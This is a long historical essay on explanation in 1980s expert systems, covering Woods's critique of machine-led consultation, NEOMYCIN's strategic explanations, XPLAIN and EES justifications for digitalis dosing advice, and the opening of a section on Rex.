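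Suppose a customer phones to say the copier "keeps jamming". The customer may have found paper stuck inside, or may only have seen a warning light. A call-taker who hears doubt in the customer's voice can ask what the machine is doing now, and may learn that there is no paper in it. If the call-taker simply enters "paper jam", the program's trace would accurately list the rules it applied, but the program would have applied them to a fact that nobody had established.

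People make many small repairs of this type in conversation. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman argues that successful interaction depends on people detecting differences in understanding and either repairing or using them. She also argues that plans are inherently vague because people make them for circumstances they cannot foresee. Designers who try to remove this vagueness by building a detailed plan into a machine may also remove the user's room to adapt.

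If that is right, deciding what a customer's words mean is already part of the diagnosis, and a program that treats the call-taker's work as data entry doesn't help with it. O'Neill describes a separate three-week study of a European call centre for office equipment, which led to designs based on this kind of cooperation. The designs were meant to bring important features of the conversation between customer and expert into situations where no expert was available.

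### Keeping the skill to disagree

A user needs some expertise to recognise a wrong answer. Woods asked how users would acquire or keep that expertise if the machine did most of the diagnosing. People learn to solve problems partly by solving them, and operators likewise need practice to develop the manual skills they use when automatic controls fail. Bainbridge (1983) had noted a related irony in industrial automation, that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

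Woods wrote in 1985 that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions. He suggested that users might notice when an answer looks odd for the type of problem, or remember that the machine usually goes wrong in that situation. He did not know how much expertise either clue required, or whether a deeper explanation would improve people's judgement.

The success of rule traces in debugging does not show that they help technicians. Woods noted that the builders of expert systems relied heavily on specialists and knowledge engineers who could detect and correct wrong output. These people already knew the subject or the program well. A technician who consults the finished system about an unfamiliar problem has less knowledge to check the answer against.

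Users could protect themselves by working out their own solution first and then comparing it with the machine's. Woods called this a redundant arrangement, since user and machine do the same job, and contrasted it with a diverse one in which each contributes something different. He left open which would be more reliable. Comparing answers keeps users in practice, but they still face the double bind when the two answers disagree.

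Some companies had commercial reasons to explain less, though the evidence is anecdotes from one researcher, Woods. Woods had heard developers worry that a series of rule traces would help competitors build a similar product. Others dismissed efforts to explain diagnosis well because a technician who learned from the explanations might leave and compete with the company.

### Persuasion and error detection

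An explanation can improve decisions by persuading users to accept correct advice or by helping them detect wrong advice. An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters.

Let *p* be the machine's accuracy. Let *a* be the chance that the user accepts right advice, and *r* the chance that the user rejects wrong advice. A user who rejects the advice then tries to solve the problem alone, and succeeds with probability *s* if the advice was right and *t* if it was wrong. The accuracy of the pair is:

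Joint accuracy = *p*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*] + (1 − *p*)*rt*

The first term covers cases when the machine is right, and the user either accepts its answer or rejects it and finds a right answer anyway. The second term covers cases when the machine is wrong, and the user has to reject its answer and then solve the problem.

Suppose the machine is right 85% of the time (*p* = 0.85), *s* is 0.7, and *t* is 0.5 because the problems the machine gets wrong tend to be harder. With no explanation, users accept 90% of right advice and reject 30% of wrong advice. Joint accuracy is then 0.85 × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.7) + 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.5, or 84.7%. The table compares this with the joint accuracy under two kinds of explanation.

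| | Right advice accepted (*a*) | Wrong advice rejected (*r*) | Joint accuracy | All advice accepted | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 90% | 30% | 84.7% | 87.0% | 105 |
| Persuasive explanation | 98% | 10% | 85.2% | 96.8% | 135 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 95% | 70% | 89.0% | 85.3% | 45 |

Without an explanation, the technician and machine together are slightly less accurate than the machine alone, which is right 85% of the time. Woods had warned that this could happen, citing Robinson and Sorkin (1985). The persuasive explanation raises joint accuracy by only half a percentage point, and technicians accept 30 more wrong answers in every 1,000 cases. The explanation that exposes errors raises joint accuracy by more than four points.

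Developers who judged these explanations by how often users took the machine's advice would choose the wrong one. The persuasive explanation has by far the highest overall acceptance rate. The most accurate pair has the lowest, because its users reject so many wrong answers.

Woods suggested analysing the filtering of advice with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise. The theory separates sensitivity (how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong) from the response criterion (how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting advice). The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′*, is about 0.76 with no explanation, 0.77 with the persuasive explanation, and 2.17 with the explanation that exposes errors. Users of the persuasive explanation are more willing to accept any advice than users with no explanation, but barely better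 at judging it.

Persuasion can still be worthwhile. In this example, each extra percentage point of right advice that users accept adds about 0.26 points to joint accuracy, while each extra point of wrong advice that they reject adds less than 0.08. If users were refusing half of a good machine's advice, persuading them to accept more of it would help a great deal. But these users already accept 90% of the right advice and miss 70% of the errors, so they have little to gain from more persuasion and much more to gain from catching errors.

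The example also shows how losing skill lowers joint accuracy. If *s* fell to 0.5 and *t* to 0.3, joint accuracy with the explanation that exposes errors would be 86.0%, only one point above the machine alone. Users would notice as many wrong answers as before but would less often know what to do about them. The formula counts every error equally, but in medicine or power generation a rare error may matter more than many common ones.

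### Are acceptance and accuracy separate problems?

Developers of medical expert systems responded to such criticism by treating accuracy and acceptance as separate problems. Woods quotes Langlotz and Shortliffe (1983), who wrote that "excellent decision making performance does not guarantee user acceptance". They proposed adding other useful features to the same computer, such as electronic forms and standard reports, to make physicians more willing to use it. Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber (1983) suggested letting physicians enter the facts they thought important, even if the program did not use them.

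Woods answered that this blamed users for the lack of acceptance. He thought poor acceptance was very often a symptom of a poor fit between the person and the machine, such as the machine's control of the interaction. The suggestion about unused facts supports his point. A physician might feel more involved after entering such a fact, but the program would reach the same answer without using it, even if the fact was important enough to correct a mistake.

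The developers were right that accuracy alone does not bring acceptance. Physicians in Teach and Shortliffe's survey cared more about explanations than about freedom from error. But that doesn't mean designers should pursue acceptance for its own sake, because acceptance can rise while users become worse at catching mistakes, as the constructed example shows. Woods's explanation of why users reject advice is less well supported, because he argued from other kinds of automation and from mathematical models and did not measure how often poor cooperation was the cause.

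Woods proposed that users treat the machine's output as evidence for their own decisions, much as a person in charge uses information from staff. Studies of human advisers supported this view, since the more successful advisers shared control of the conversation. But in the mathematical models he cites, the machine's evidence quickly loses value if the machine is biased for or against certain events, even when it is otherwise a sensitive detector.

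Woods described two ways to build such a system. Some developers, including Langlotz and Shortliffe, were working on programs that commented on a plan the user had already made. Others were designing graphic displays that let users examine the problem themselves and warned them about unmet requirements and possible side effects.

Woods also wanted designers to find out what people found difficult before building anything. In some workplaces, for example, operators settle too early on one explanation of a fault and stop considering others. He asked whether a machine that offered its own solution would broaden their search or narrow it further. If it narrowed the search, it would make the original difficulty worse, even if its solutions were usually correct.

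## How NEOMYCIN explained its diagnostic strategy

NEOMYCIN kept the consultation format that Woods criticised, in which the program asks questions and the user answers them. Clancey and Letsinger wanted it to have better reasons for its questions. They separated the diagnostic strategy in MYCIN's knowledge from the medical facts, so that the program could explain why it asked a question at a particular point in a case.

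### Taking MYCIN's rules apart

The group started by studying a physician rather than MYCIN's rules. Clancey (1985), in *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, recalls that in 1980 they began giving cases to the physician, Timothy Beckett, and letting him ask for facts in any order. Before answering each request, they tried to find out why he had thought of it, because he might otherwise use the answer to rationalise the question. At first they wanted only to classify diseases and findings, but Beckett's approach was so clear, and so different from MYCIN's, that they decided to model it.

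NEOMYCIN also had to start earlier in a case than MYCIN did. A physician who consulted MYCIN already suspected meningitis and had ordered a laboratory culture. NEOMYCIN started from complaints such as a headache and had to consider meningitis alongside other explanations, such as migraine or a brain abscess.

Clancey and Letsinger use MYCIN's alcoholic rule to show how they reorganised the old knowledge. The rule treats alcoholism as evidence for Diplococcus pneumoniae in an adult with bacterial meningitis, and its parts went to different places:

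| What MYCIN's rule contained | Where NEOMYCIN kept it |
|---|---|
| the order of the clauses, from meningitis to bacterial meningitis to the organism | a classification of diseases, and a separate strategy for searching it |
| the clause about the patient's age | a screening rule about who is likely to be an alcoholic |
| the clause about circumstantial evidence | general rules for weighing evidence |
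| the link between alcoholism and Diplococcus | a medical rule that states only this link |

They also stored the causal steps behind such links as text.

### Tasks, metarules and end conditions

NEOMYCIN's strategy consists of tasks and metarules. A task is a goal, such as testing a hypothesis or finding out more about a symptom. A metarule is a conditional step towards completing a task. Its if-part checks the medical knowledge and the state of the case, and its then-part starts another task, applies a medical rule or prompts the user for a fact. Many metarules refer to the differential, the list of diagnoses under consideration.

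One metarule, for example, applies when two possible diagnoses differ in some feature of the disease process, and it makes the program ask a question that separates them. In a case from Clancey and Letsinger's paper, the possible diagnoses included a brain abscess, which affects one place, and chronic meningitis, which is more widespread. The program therefore asked about focal neurological signs, which point to damage in one part of the nervous system. The metarule names neither disease. Hasling and colleagues counted 30 tasks and 74 metarules in 1983, none of which mentioned medicine, whereas Davis's earlier metarules for MYCIN had ranked rules about particular bacteria. By 1985 Clancey counted 45 tasks and 80 metarules.

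Each task specifies whether the program goes through the task's metarules once or repeatedly, and whether it stops going down the list when one succeeds. A task may also have an end condition, a test for abandoning the task early. The program checks this condition whenever a metarule succeeds. A task also inherits the end conditions of the tasks above it. Suppose the program is exploring individual diagnoses when an answer suggests a disease from a new category. The differential is now wider, so the program abandons the exploration and returns to comparing categories.

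### From a task to a question

Hasling and colleagues print a NEOMYCIN consultation about Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. After learning that the headache had lasted ten days, the program asked how severe it was. It reached this question in four steps:

1. It was working on the task of identifying the problem, for which it had collected Mary's complaints.
2. The headache was a new finding, so the program took up the task of considering recent findings.
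3. This led to the task of characterising the headache. One metarule for this task looks for a fact that the user can supply and that characterises the current finding. Severity characterises a headache, so the metarule succeeded.
4. The metarule's action was to find out the severity, so the program asked the user.

The user could go back up these steps by typing WHY repeatedly. The program first replied that it was trying to characterise the data it had just obtained and develop the differential, and that severity is a characterising feature of headache. Its second reply was that it was trying to thoroughly consider recent findings, and its third was that it was gathering the chief complaint and major problems. Each reply named a task and the condition that had made a metarule succeed.

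Users could ask HOW to see the steps the program used to carry out a task. Question 14 was whether a biopsy had ever shown granulomas, which are small clumps of inflamed tissue. When the user typed WHY, the program replied that it was trying to decide whether Mary had tuberculosis, and that granulomas would make tuberculosis more likely. When the user then asked HOW, the program listed the medical rules it had already applied, which concerned risk factors for tuberculosis, focal neurological signs and weakened defences. It also listed the rule it was applying and the next step.

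When a user typed WHY in response to a question, MYCIN cited the medical rule that needed the answer. NEOMYCIN instead cited the metarule that had started the current task, and in response to HOW it reported the actions of that task's metarules. These explanations were still rule traces, because NEOMYCIN filled in its English templates from a record it made as it ran. The record listed each task, the finding or hypothesis the task concerned, and the metarule that had started it. NEOMYCIN's explanations could therefore be as accurate as MYCIN's while also covering the diagnostic strategy, which MYCIN could not explain.

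### The hospitalisation question

In question 17, NEOMYCIN asked whether the patient, Mary, had been in hospital recently. When the user typed WHY, it replied that it was trying to round out the diagnostic information by looking generally into her medical history and reviewing the body's systems. It added that some general questions it had not yet asked could help with the diagnosis.

The user could also ask HOW about the larger task of developing the differential from Mary's history and a physical examination. The program replied that it had first formed a general idea of the problem and placed it in a broad category, had then confirmed and refined the differential through specific questions, and was now filling in the remaining information.

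These stages match three metarules that Clancey lists in order for this task. The first applies if the program has not yet examined the broader categories that contain the current diagnoses. The second applies if it has not yet pursued every diagnosis on the list, and the third if general questions remain. The program therefore asked about hospitalization only when the first two metarules no longer applied. In Clancey and Letsinger's case of Mike, a four-year-old with double vision, NEOMYCIN also asked about a recent hospital stay last, after asking about fever, tuberculosis and travel, and then medications.

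This is a much better answer than MYCIN could give about the order of its questions, but it does not explain why it is useful to ask about hospital stays. Clancey explains that the question reveals any serious illness the patient has had. If there have been no hospital stays, illnesses or drugs, the physician can be fairly confident that the patient is typical in other respects.

The expert teacher in Clancey's classroom transcripts gave his students a similar reason for asking about medications and other medical problems. The answers help show whether the patient has weakened defences, in which case the physician must consider many more diseases. He told students to ask these questions early, because the answers show how soon they can narrow the diagnosis. NEOMYCIN asked these questions late in Mary's and Mike's cases. A physician who read its explanation could at least see this order and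 object to it.

### Concrete and abstract wording

Hasling and colleagues wanted NEOMYCIN to explain both what it was doing in a particular case and the general principle behind it. In their example, the program asks whether a patient is taking any medications. A concrete explanation is that it is checking whether she is taking penicillin. A fuller one adds the principle that it asks "a general question before a specific one when possible". A student could apply this principle to other questions, for example by asking about travel before asking about a particular region.

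The program could explain the same metarule in concrete or abstract terms. When asked why it had posed the question about Mary's headache, it explained concretely that severity is a characterising feature of headache. If the user typed ABSTRACT, it replied that a datum it could request was a characterising feature of the recent finding under consideration. The abstract wording is hard to follow without the headache as an example, and Hasling and colleagues thought it reasonable to use concrete explanations in a consultation whenever possible.

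The program also adjusted some of its vocabulary to suit the user. At the start of a session, users identified themselves as experts in either medicine or the system. A system expert might read that fever "triggers" infection, while a medical expert would read that fever "is strongly associated with" infection.

### Design criteria and lessons

Hasling and colleagues chose this vocabulary because they wanted the explanations to be useful to the program's designers as well as its end users. This was one of their five criteria. The explanations should also not assume a particular kind of user, since the group eventually wanted to teach students with them. They should be informative, which ruled out giving only a rule number or task name. They should be available in both concrete and abstract form, and they should go down to the lowest level of interest, which for debugging meant individual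 tasks and rules.

The last criterion made some explanations tedious. Four of the eight lines in NEOMYCIN's reply about tuberculosis said that the program had thoroughly considered, or would thoroughly consider, recent findings. Hasling and colleagues planned to develop ways to summarise a consultation and choose the right amount of detail for each user, but had not yet done so.

The main lesson for NEOMYCIN's developers was that a program can state general principles only if its strategy is represented explicitly and contains no subject matter. They also learned that the tasks and metarules had to cover all of the program's control decisions, because the explanations had gaps when a LISP function or a chain of medical rules made some of those decisions. They therefore rewrote two of MYCIN's functions, for acquiring data and for applying rules, as tasks and metarules.

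The paper is inconsistent about whether this helped users. It calls the additional explanation uninformative for most of them, because it includes details such as the program asking a question after it failed to infer the answer. In its conclusion, however, the paper says the rewritten functions made the purpose of the program's actions clearer. Both could be true for different readers, since a programmer looking for a fault might need a step that a physician would want to skip.

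Hasling and colleagues report only one finding about users, in a single sentence. They say trials showed that people need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate strategic explanations, but they don't say who took part or what the participants did. If the finding is right, it limits the program's value for teaching, because beginners would need to learn a good deal of medicine before the strategy meant much to them.

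### Tests of the diagnostic model

Hasling and colleagues report no controlled test of the explanations on users. Clancey evaluated the diagnostic model two years later and also reports none. He wrote that he could set out the issues but could not describe formal, completed experiments.

The group ran NEOMYCIN on ten cases from an earlier blinded evaluation of MYCIN, and Clancey judged its conclusions "reasonably close" to MYCIN's. In preliminary runs, Clancey and Letsinger had found that it reached comparable results with fewer questions. The group mainly tested the program on cases that began with very similar findings but had different correct diagnoses, to check that it did not pursue meningitis every time.

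Clancey also considered what it would take to prove that the program always reached the right diagnosis. The program would have to put the correct disease, or a broader category containing it, on the differential, then examine that hypothesis and the categories above it, and then refine it. Working through this argument revealed a missing metarule, without which the program never examined the broader categories for one type of hypothesis.

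These checks show that the group could separate strategy from medical facts without obviously harming the program's diagnoses, but they provide little evidence about its explanations. Clancey's evidence for the explanations was that the prototype's terms were apparently close to the expert's own. He proposed a harder test using transcripts of six classroom cases. A program based on NEOMYCIN would predict when the teacher would interrupt a student and what he would say. This test would have required more cases in NEOMYCIN's field, or a program that covered more of medicine.

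### What a stated strategy leaves unexplained

A strategic explanation can show why the program asks a question at a particular point without justifying the medical facts behind it. When NEOMYCIN asked whether Mary had a fever, it explained that it was trying to decide whether she had an infection and that fever is strongly associated with infection. A user who doubted that association would need a different kind of explanation, such as the causal text that Clancey and Letsinger stored with their rules.

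The metarules also need reasons, but Clancey acknowledged that NEOMYCIN did not represent the reasons for their order. He had found the same problem with the clauses in MYCIN's rules. He traced the metarules' order to sources including the limits of human memory, the mathematics of search, how common diseases are, and the cost of tests, though some of it was arbitrary. Hasling and colleagues left explanations of the metarules and their order to future work.

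The principle of asking general questions first shows why these reasons matter. Clancey notes that it saves effort only if the program would otherwise ask several specific questions, and if the answer to the general one is often no. Suppose the program would ask about *n* drugs, and a patient takes no medication with probability *q*. If a "yes" to the general question leaves all *n* drugs to ask about, then asking it first takes an average of:

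1 + (1 − *q*)*n* questions

This is fewer than *n* only if *qn* is greater than 1. If half of all patients take no medication, the general question reduces the average number of questions from 4 to 3 when there are four drugs to ask about, but raises it from 1 to 1.5 when penicillin is the only drug of interest. The general question may still be worth asking then, because the patient might mention another drug that matters. But a student who learned only the principle would not know when to ignore it.

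The method also depends on finding a strategy that an expert can put into words. Clancey wrote that Beckett was an unusually good teacher and that other experts' explanations might not work as well. But not all of the strategy came from Beckett. Clancey was confident that the search was complete mostly because of mathematical ideas that Beckett had never mentioned. He also believed that experts are generally not conscious of some of the steps, especially how they react to new findings. NEOMYCIN reported one such step when it explained that it was thoroughly considering Mary's headache.

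An expert's question can also have more than one purpose. When the interviewer asked why pregnancy mattered, the physician answered that it makes some infections, including those caused by the fungus Coccidioides, more likely to spread through the body. The interviewer then suggested that the question was of more general interest, and the physician agreed but added that it was also relevant to the fungus. In NEOMYCIN's terms, he could have been asking a general question or testing a particular hypothesis. NEOMYCIN's record would show which task had led the program to ask about pregnancy, but not a physician's purpose in asking the same question.

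## How XPLAIN justified a program's advice

NEOMYCIN could explain why it asked a question at a certain point in a case, but it did not justify the medical facts it relied on. At about the same time, William Swartout, a doctoral student at MIT, was trying to make a program give medical reasons for its advice, drawn from the reasoning that had gone into writing the program. His system, XPLAIN, wrote parts of an expert system automatically and recorded why each part was there.

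### The Digitalis Therapy Advisor and the 1979 trials

Swartout started from an existing program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. The right dose is hard to find. As Swartout explains in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), a toxic dose is only about twice a helpful one, whereas for aspirin the ratio is about 20 to 1. He cites studies suggesting that as many as 20% of hospital patients on digitalis showed toxic symptoms, and that up to 30% of those patients died. Some of the abnormal heart rhythms digitalis causes also look like signs that it isn't working, so a physician may raise the dose when the patient should stop taking it.

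Pauker, Silverman and Gorry developed the Digitalis Therapy Advisor at MIT in the 1970s. It recommended a lower dose for patients with conditions that increase sensitivity to digitalis. After a patient had taken some of the drug, the physician ran the program again and entered the effects, and the program adjusted its recommendation. Swartout had already added some explanations to it in 1977.

In the spring of 1979 he held informal trials to find out what users wanted to know. Medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, and Swartout answered them himself. He taped and transcribed the sessions but did no formal analysis, and he doesn't report how many people took part. He found three kinds of question:

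- **Method.** One user asked how the program calculated its "body store goal", because the figure was lower than the user had expected.
- **Justification.** Another asked why the program wanted to reduce the dose temporarily. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.
- **Meaning.** The program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable. The user wasn't sure how to answer, because the patient's kidneys were working abnormally but had not changed recently.

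Swartout (1981) reports in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that the old Advisor could answer the question about method but not the one about justification. To clear up the confusion about "stable", a program would have to represent how the user's understanding of the word differed from its own. XPLAIN did not attempt this either.

### What translated code left out

The old Advisor produced its explanations in much the same way as MYCIN, by translating its code and a record of its run into English. One example concerns a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid. When the user entered this fact, the program carried out four steps, and its explanation listed them all:

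1. It added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions".
2. It removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions", which left four others.
3. It set the "factor of reduction due to myxedema" to 0.67.
4. It added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction".

Only the change to the factor of reduction affects the dose. The other steps are bookkeeping that let the program record why it had made a reduction. A physician keeps track of this without thinking and would probably find the list confusing. The explanation also omits a plain statement that the program will reduce the dose, although a factor of 0.67 cuts it by about a third. It also leaves out the reason a patient with an underactive thyroid should receive less digitalis.

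The Advisor's answers to WHY had the same gap. When the user typed WHY at the prompt for the patient's blood calcium level, the answer listed the top goal, which was to begin therapy; one step toward it, which was to check sensitivities; and the current step, which was to check sensitivity due to calcium.

Swartout (1983) argued in *XPLAIN* that better translation could not solve this problem, because the code, like MYCIN's rules, did not contain the reason behind it. The programmer needed that reason to write the code, but the computer could run the code without it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does.

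Developers could instead write the reasons in English and store them with the relevant parts of the program. Swartout called this canned text. It works well enough in a small program, but the programmer has to foresee every question. The computer also has no representation of what the text means, so it cannot shorten an explanation or compare one case with another.

The more serious risk is that the stored text and the code may no longer match, because a programmer can change either one without changing the other. Suppose the Advisor reduces the dose when calcium is above 10, and the text gives that figure. If a programmer later raises the threshold to 11 and forgets to update the text, the program will run normally but misinform physicians about what it does. Explanations translated from the code avoid this problem, and Swartout wanted to keep that advantage while adding the missing reasons.

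### The five parts of XPLAIN

His solution was to have a computer write the Advisor's code from medical knowledge and record how it had done so. XPLAIN had five parts:

| Part | What it did or contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain model | facts about the field, such as causes and classifications | high blood calcium increases the heart's automaticity |
| Domain principles | general methods for using those facts | give less of a drug to a patient whose condition makes its harmful effects worse |
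| Writer | an automatic programmer that combined facts and methods into code | a check for high calcium that reduces the dose |
| Refinement structure | the Writer's record of how it turned each goal into more specific ones | the link between "anticipate toxicity" and the calcium check |
| English generator | a program that turned parts of the record into English | the reply to WHY |

Automaticity is the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. When several parts set the pace at once, the patient may develop a dangerous rhythm.

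Swartout compared the domain model to what medical students learn in class during their first two years, and the domain principles to what they learn over the next two by watching experienced physicians. The fact that calcium and digitalis both increase automaticity belongs in the domain model because it describes the body rather than what a physician should do.

### From a goal to a calcium check

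The Writer did its work before any physician used the Advisor. It produced the check for high calcium as follows:

1. It started with the goal of administering digitalis and divided this into more specific goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity.
2. It looked for a domain principle that matched this goal and found one that applied to any drug. The principle's method was to reduce the dose if a certain finding was present, and otherwise to leave the dose alone.
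3. The principle also contained a pattern, the domain rationale, that defined which findings counted. The finding and an increased level of the drug had to cause the same dangerous change in the patient.
4. The Writer searched the domain model for this pattern. High calcium matched because it increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening heart rhythm. Too much digitalis can do the same. Low potassium also matched.
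5. It filled in the method for each match. For calcium, the result was an instruction to reduce the dose of digitalis if the patient's calcium was high. The Writer saved the match for later use in explanations.
6. It kept refining these steps until it reached basic operations, such as multiplying two numbers.

The Writer also had to work out how the Advisor should handle a patient with both high calcium and low potassium. It first used the domain model to confirm that neither condition caused the other and that their effects were additive. It then put the two checks in sequence, so that the second started from the dose the first had produced.

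In one of Swartout's examples, high calcium multiplies the dose by 0.8, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.20. If low potassium had the same factor, a patient with both conditions would receive 0.16. But if the high calcium had caused the low potassium, applying both factors would count one problem twice, and the right dose would be 0.20. The principle also required the Writer to reduce doses by multiplying, because repeated subtraction could produce a dose below zero.

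### What the physician saw

In a sample consultation, the finished Advisor asked for the patient's potassium level, and the user typed WHY. The Advisor replied that it was anticipating digitalis toxicity. It explained that low potassium and increased digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so it would reduce the dose if it found low potassium.

The program then asked about calcium, and the user typed WHY again. The answer was shorter because the generator kept track of what it had already explained. The new explanation was that high calcium also increases automaticity and that, as with low potassium, the program would reduce the dose if it found this condition.

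XPLAIN's English generator assembled each answer from the refinement structure. It took the opening from the goal above the current step, the medical reason from the domain rationale, and the conclusion from the method that the Writer had filled in. The generator was fairly simple, and Swartout attributed most of the improvement to the refinement structure.

Users could still ask what the program had done for a particular patient. In one case, it reported that a calcium level of 13 was above the threshold of 11 and displayed the formula that had reduced the dose from 0.25 to 0.20.

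XPLAIN could also leave out the kind of bookkeeping that had cluttered the myxedema explanation. Developers could mark a step in a domain principle as of interest only to programmers, and the generator then omitted it from explanations for physicians. Each mark applied to all the code the Writer produced from that step, so developers did not have to mark every check separately. Someone maintaining the program could choose to see the hidden steps.

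The refinement structure also let XPLAIN give more general explanations. The old Advisor could only list the sensitivities it checked, first calcium, then potassium, and so on. XPLAIN could give the principle behind the list, which was to look for findings that cause the same dangerous change as too much digitalis and to reduce the dose for each one. A student who understood this principle could judge whether another finding belonged on the list.

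### Why the justification matched the code

The Writer added the calcium check to the program after finding causal links in the domain model, and XPLAIN's generator cited those same links to justify the check. XPLAIN's justifications therefore matched the code, though unlike MYCIN's traces they were not translations of it.

If a developer deleted the link between calcium and automaticity and ran the Writer again, the new Advisor would contain neither the check nor its justification. With canned text, the developer would have to remember to change both. XPLAIN's advantage depends on developers changing the medical knowledge and rerunning the Writer. If they edited the generated code by hand, it could stop matching its justification, as can happen with canned text.

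XPLAIN answered WHY by describing how the Writer had derived the Advisor's instructions, not what the Advisor computed when it ran. During a consultation, the Advisor only compared 13 with 11 and multiplied the dose by 0.8, without using any knowledge of automaticity. If MYCIN's developers had attached to the relevant rule the chain from tetracycline to discoloured teeth, the connection between explanation and program would still have been weaker than in XPLAIN, because the program would not have used that chain to derive the rule. Some later systems were deliberately designed without this connection and built explanations separately from their reasoning.

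### The Explainable Expert Systems framework

Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California with Robert Neches and Johanna Moore. In 1985 they described a successor to XPLAIN, the Explainable Expert Systems (EES) framework. They argued in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* that expert systems were hard both to explain and to maintain because their developers had not represented the knowledge and reasoning behind the design.

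In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, Paris criticizes conventional rules, much as Clancey criticized MYCIN, for mixing facts about the field, methods for solving problems, and definitions of terms. The mixture also makes programs harder to maintain, because a programmer who wants to change a fact has to find every rule that depends on it.

EES kept these kinds of knowledge apart. Its domain model contained facts and definitions, and its problem-solving principles took the form of plans, each with a description of the goal it could achieve. A program writer derived specific actions from them and recorded two kinds of step:

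- **Specialisation** applied a general plan to a particular case. A plan for diagnosing a faulty component, for example, could become a plan for diagnosing a faulty DECServer, a piece of computer equipment.
- **Reformulation** restated a goal when no plan matched it. If the system had no plan for evaluating a set of symptoms, it could create a separate goal for each symptom and look for plans to achieve those.

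Because the definitions were explicit, EES could also explain its terms to users. Swartout, Paris and Moore's *Explanations in knowledge systems* lists this among the framework's aims, along with justifying actions and explaining general strategies. Such explanations partly answer the kind of question the user asked in 1979 about "stable" renal function. An expert could compare the program's definition with their own, but would still have to notice that the two might differ. The framework also supported follow-up questions, which conventional explanation programs could not answer in context.

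Swartout's earlier work on digitalis gives the maintenance argument some support. After generating the code that anticipated toxicity, he extended XPLAIN to assess toxic effects that had already occurred. He had to add new facts and principles, but reused much of the domain model and did not change the Writer's algorithm. He also expected most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to work for other drugs. This suggests that the separation made the program easier for its own developer to extend, but doesn't establish how much effort it would save maintainers who had not built it.

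Swartout suggested that the record could also explain changes between versions of the program. The old Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage if potassium fell below a threshold, while a later version varied the cut according to how low the potassium was. A physician returning after a long absence might wonder why the program now recommended such a small reduction. XPLAIN discarded its old versions, but if the Writer had kept them and noted the differences, the program could have explained what had changed and why.

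### The cost of recording reasons

Before XPLAIN could justify anything, someone had to formalise the medical facts and principles in enough detail for a computer to write code from them. Swartout at first thought this would be too hard, so he planned to build the records of the program's development by hand. He later conjectured that representing the knowledge was the main difficulty, and that a computer with enough knowledge to explain a program needed little more to write it. XPLAIN's Writer also avoided several standard problems in automatic programming, such as choosing between different implementations and recovering from dead ends.

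He considered whether a computer could instead analyse a finished program and work out the reasons behind it. That would let developers explain programs that nobody had designed to be explained. But the analyser would need much the same medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and the same code may fit more than one reason.

EES recorded only part of a system's design rationale because capturing all of it was, in Paris's word, "daunting". The project concentrated on the parts that mattered most for explanation, especially how a general principle applied to a particular field or case.

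XPLAIN could regenerate only the Advisor's code for anticipating and assessing toxicity. Swartout still had to add the routines for judging whether the drug was helping, the principles for adjusting the dose in response, and the model of how the body excretes digitalis. He expected this to take a fair amount of programming but to pose no major conceptual obstacles. The 1981 version covered only three sensitivities: high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle. It did not cover surgery, so it could not have answered the question about a temporary reduction that Swartout used to illustrate the need for justification.

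Some decisions had no recorded reason even in the parts that XPLAIN did generate. When the Writer needed a number, such as the factor for high calcium, it prompted the developer for one, so the Advisor could explain why it reduced the dose but not why it reduced it by 20%. The program also could not explain the Writer's check that the effects of two conditions add up. Swartout had treated the check as a programming matter but later acknowledged that it was a medical question physicians should be able to ask about.

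The program also could not show users how much its recommendations mattered. Swartout imagined it advising a physician at 11 p.m. to wait three hours before giving the next dose. Digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours make little difference, and giving the dose early would be better than waking the patient at 2 a.m. A justification of the dose would not have helped the physician see that the timing was flexible.

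Swartout supported his claim that XPLAIN's explanations were better by comparing sample outputs. XPLAIN's samples include medical reasons that the old explanations lacked, but he reports no trial in which physicians used XPLAIN's explanations to make decisions.

### Myxedema and the limits of a faithful record

The old Advisor treated myxedema, like high calcium, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to represent this in XPLAIN, he found that the effect of myxedema did not add to the others as the domain principles required. He and his colleagues returned to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the excretion of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body, rather than making patients more sensitive to it.

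The old program's explanation was therefore an accurate report of a medical mistake. The program's advice to reduce the dose might still have been sensible, but for a different reason. A computer could not have determined which reason was correct from the code alone, because multiplying the dose by 0.67 is consistent with both.

Formalising the knowledge exposed the mistake in this case, but would not always do so. If the developers had wrongly entered myxedema in the domain model as a cause of increased automaticity, with an effect that added to the others, the Writer would have accepted it. The Advisor's explanation would then have included the false claim that myxedema increases automaticity, while accurately reporting why the code was there. A physician who knew about thyroid disease could at least have disputed that claim, whereas the old explanation gave no medical reason to dispute.

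## How Rex built explanations apart from the reasoning

XPLAIN justified the Digitalis Therapy Advisor with the same medical facts used to generate its code. Michael Wick and William Thompson deliberately loosened that connection. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), they treated explaining an answer as a complex problem separate from finding it. They developed the argument in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), writing that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, and so suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. A good explanation, they argued, often has to reorganise those steps substantially and add information to support the result. Their prototype was called Rex, short for Reconstructive Explainer.

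### Two lines through the same case

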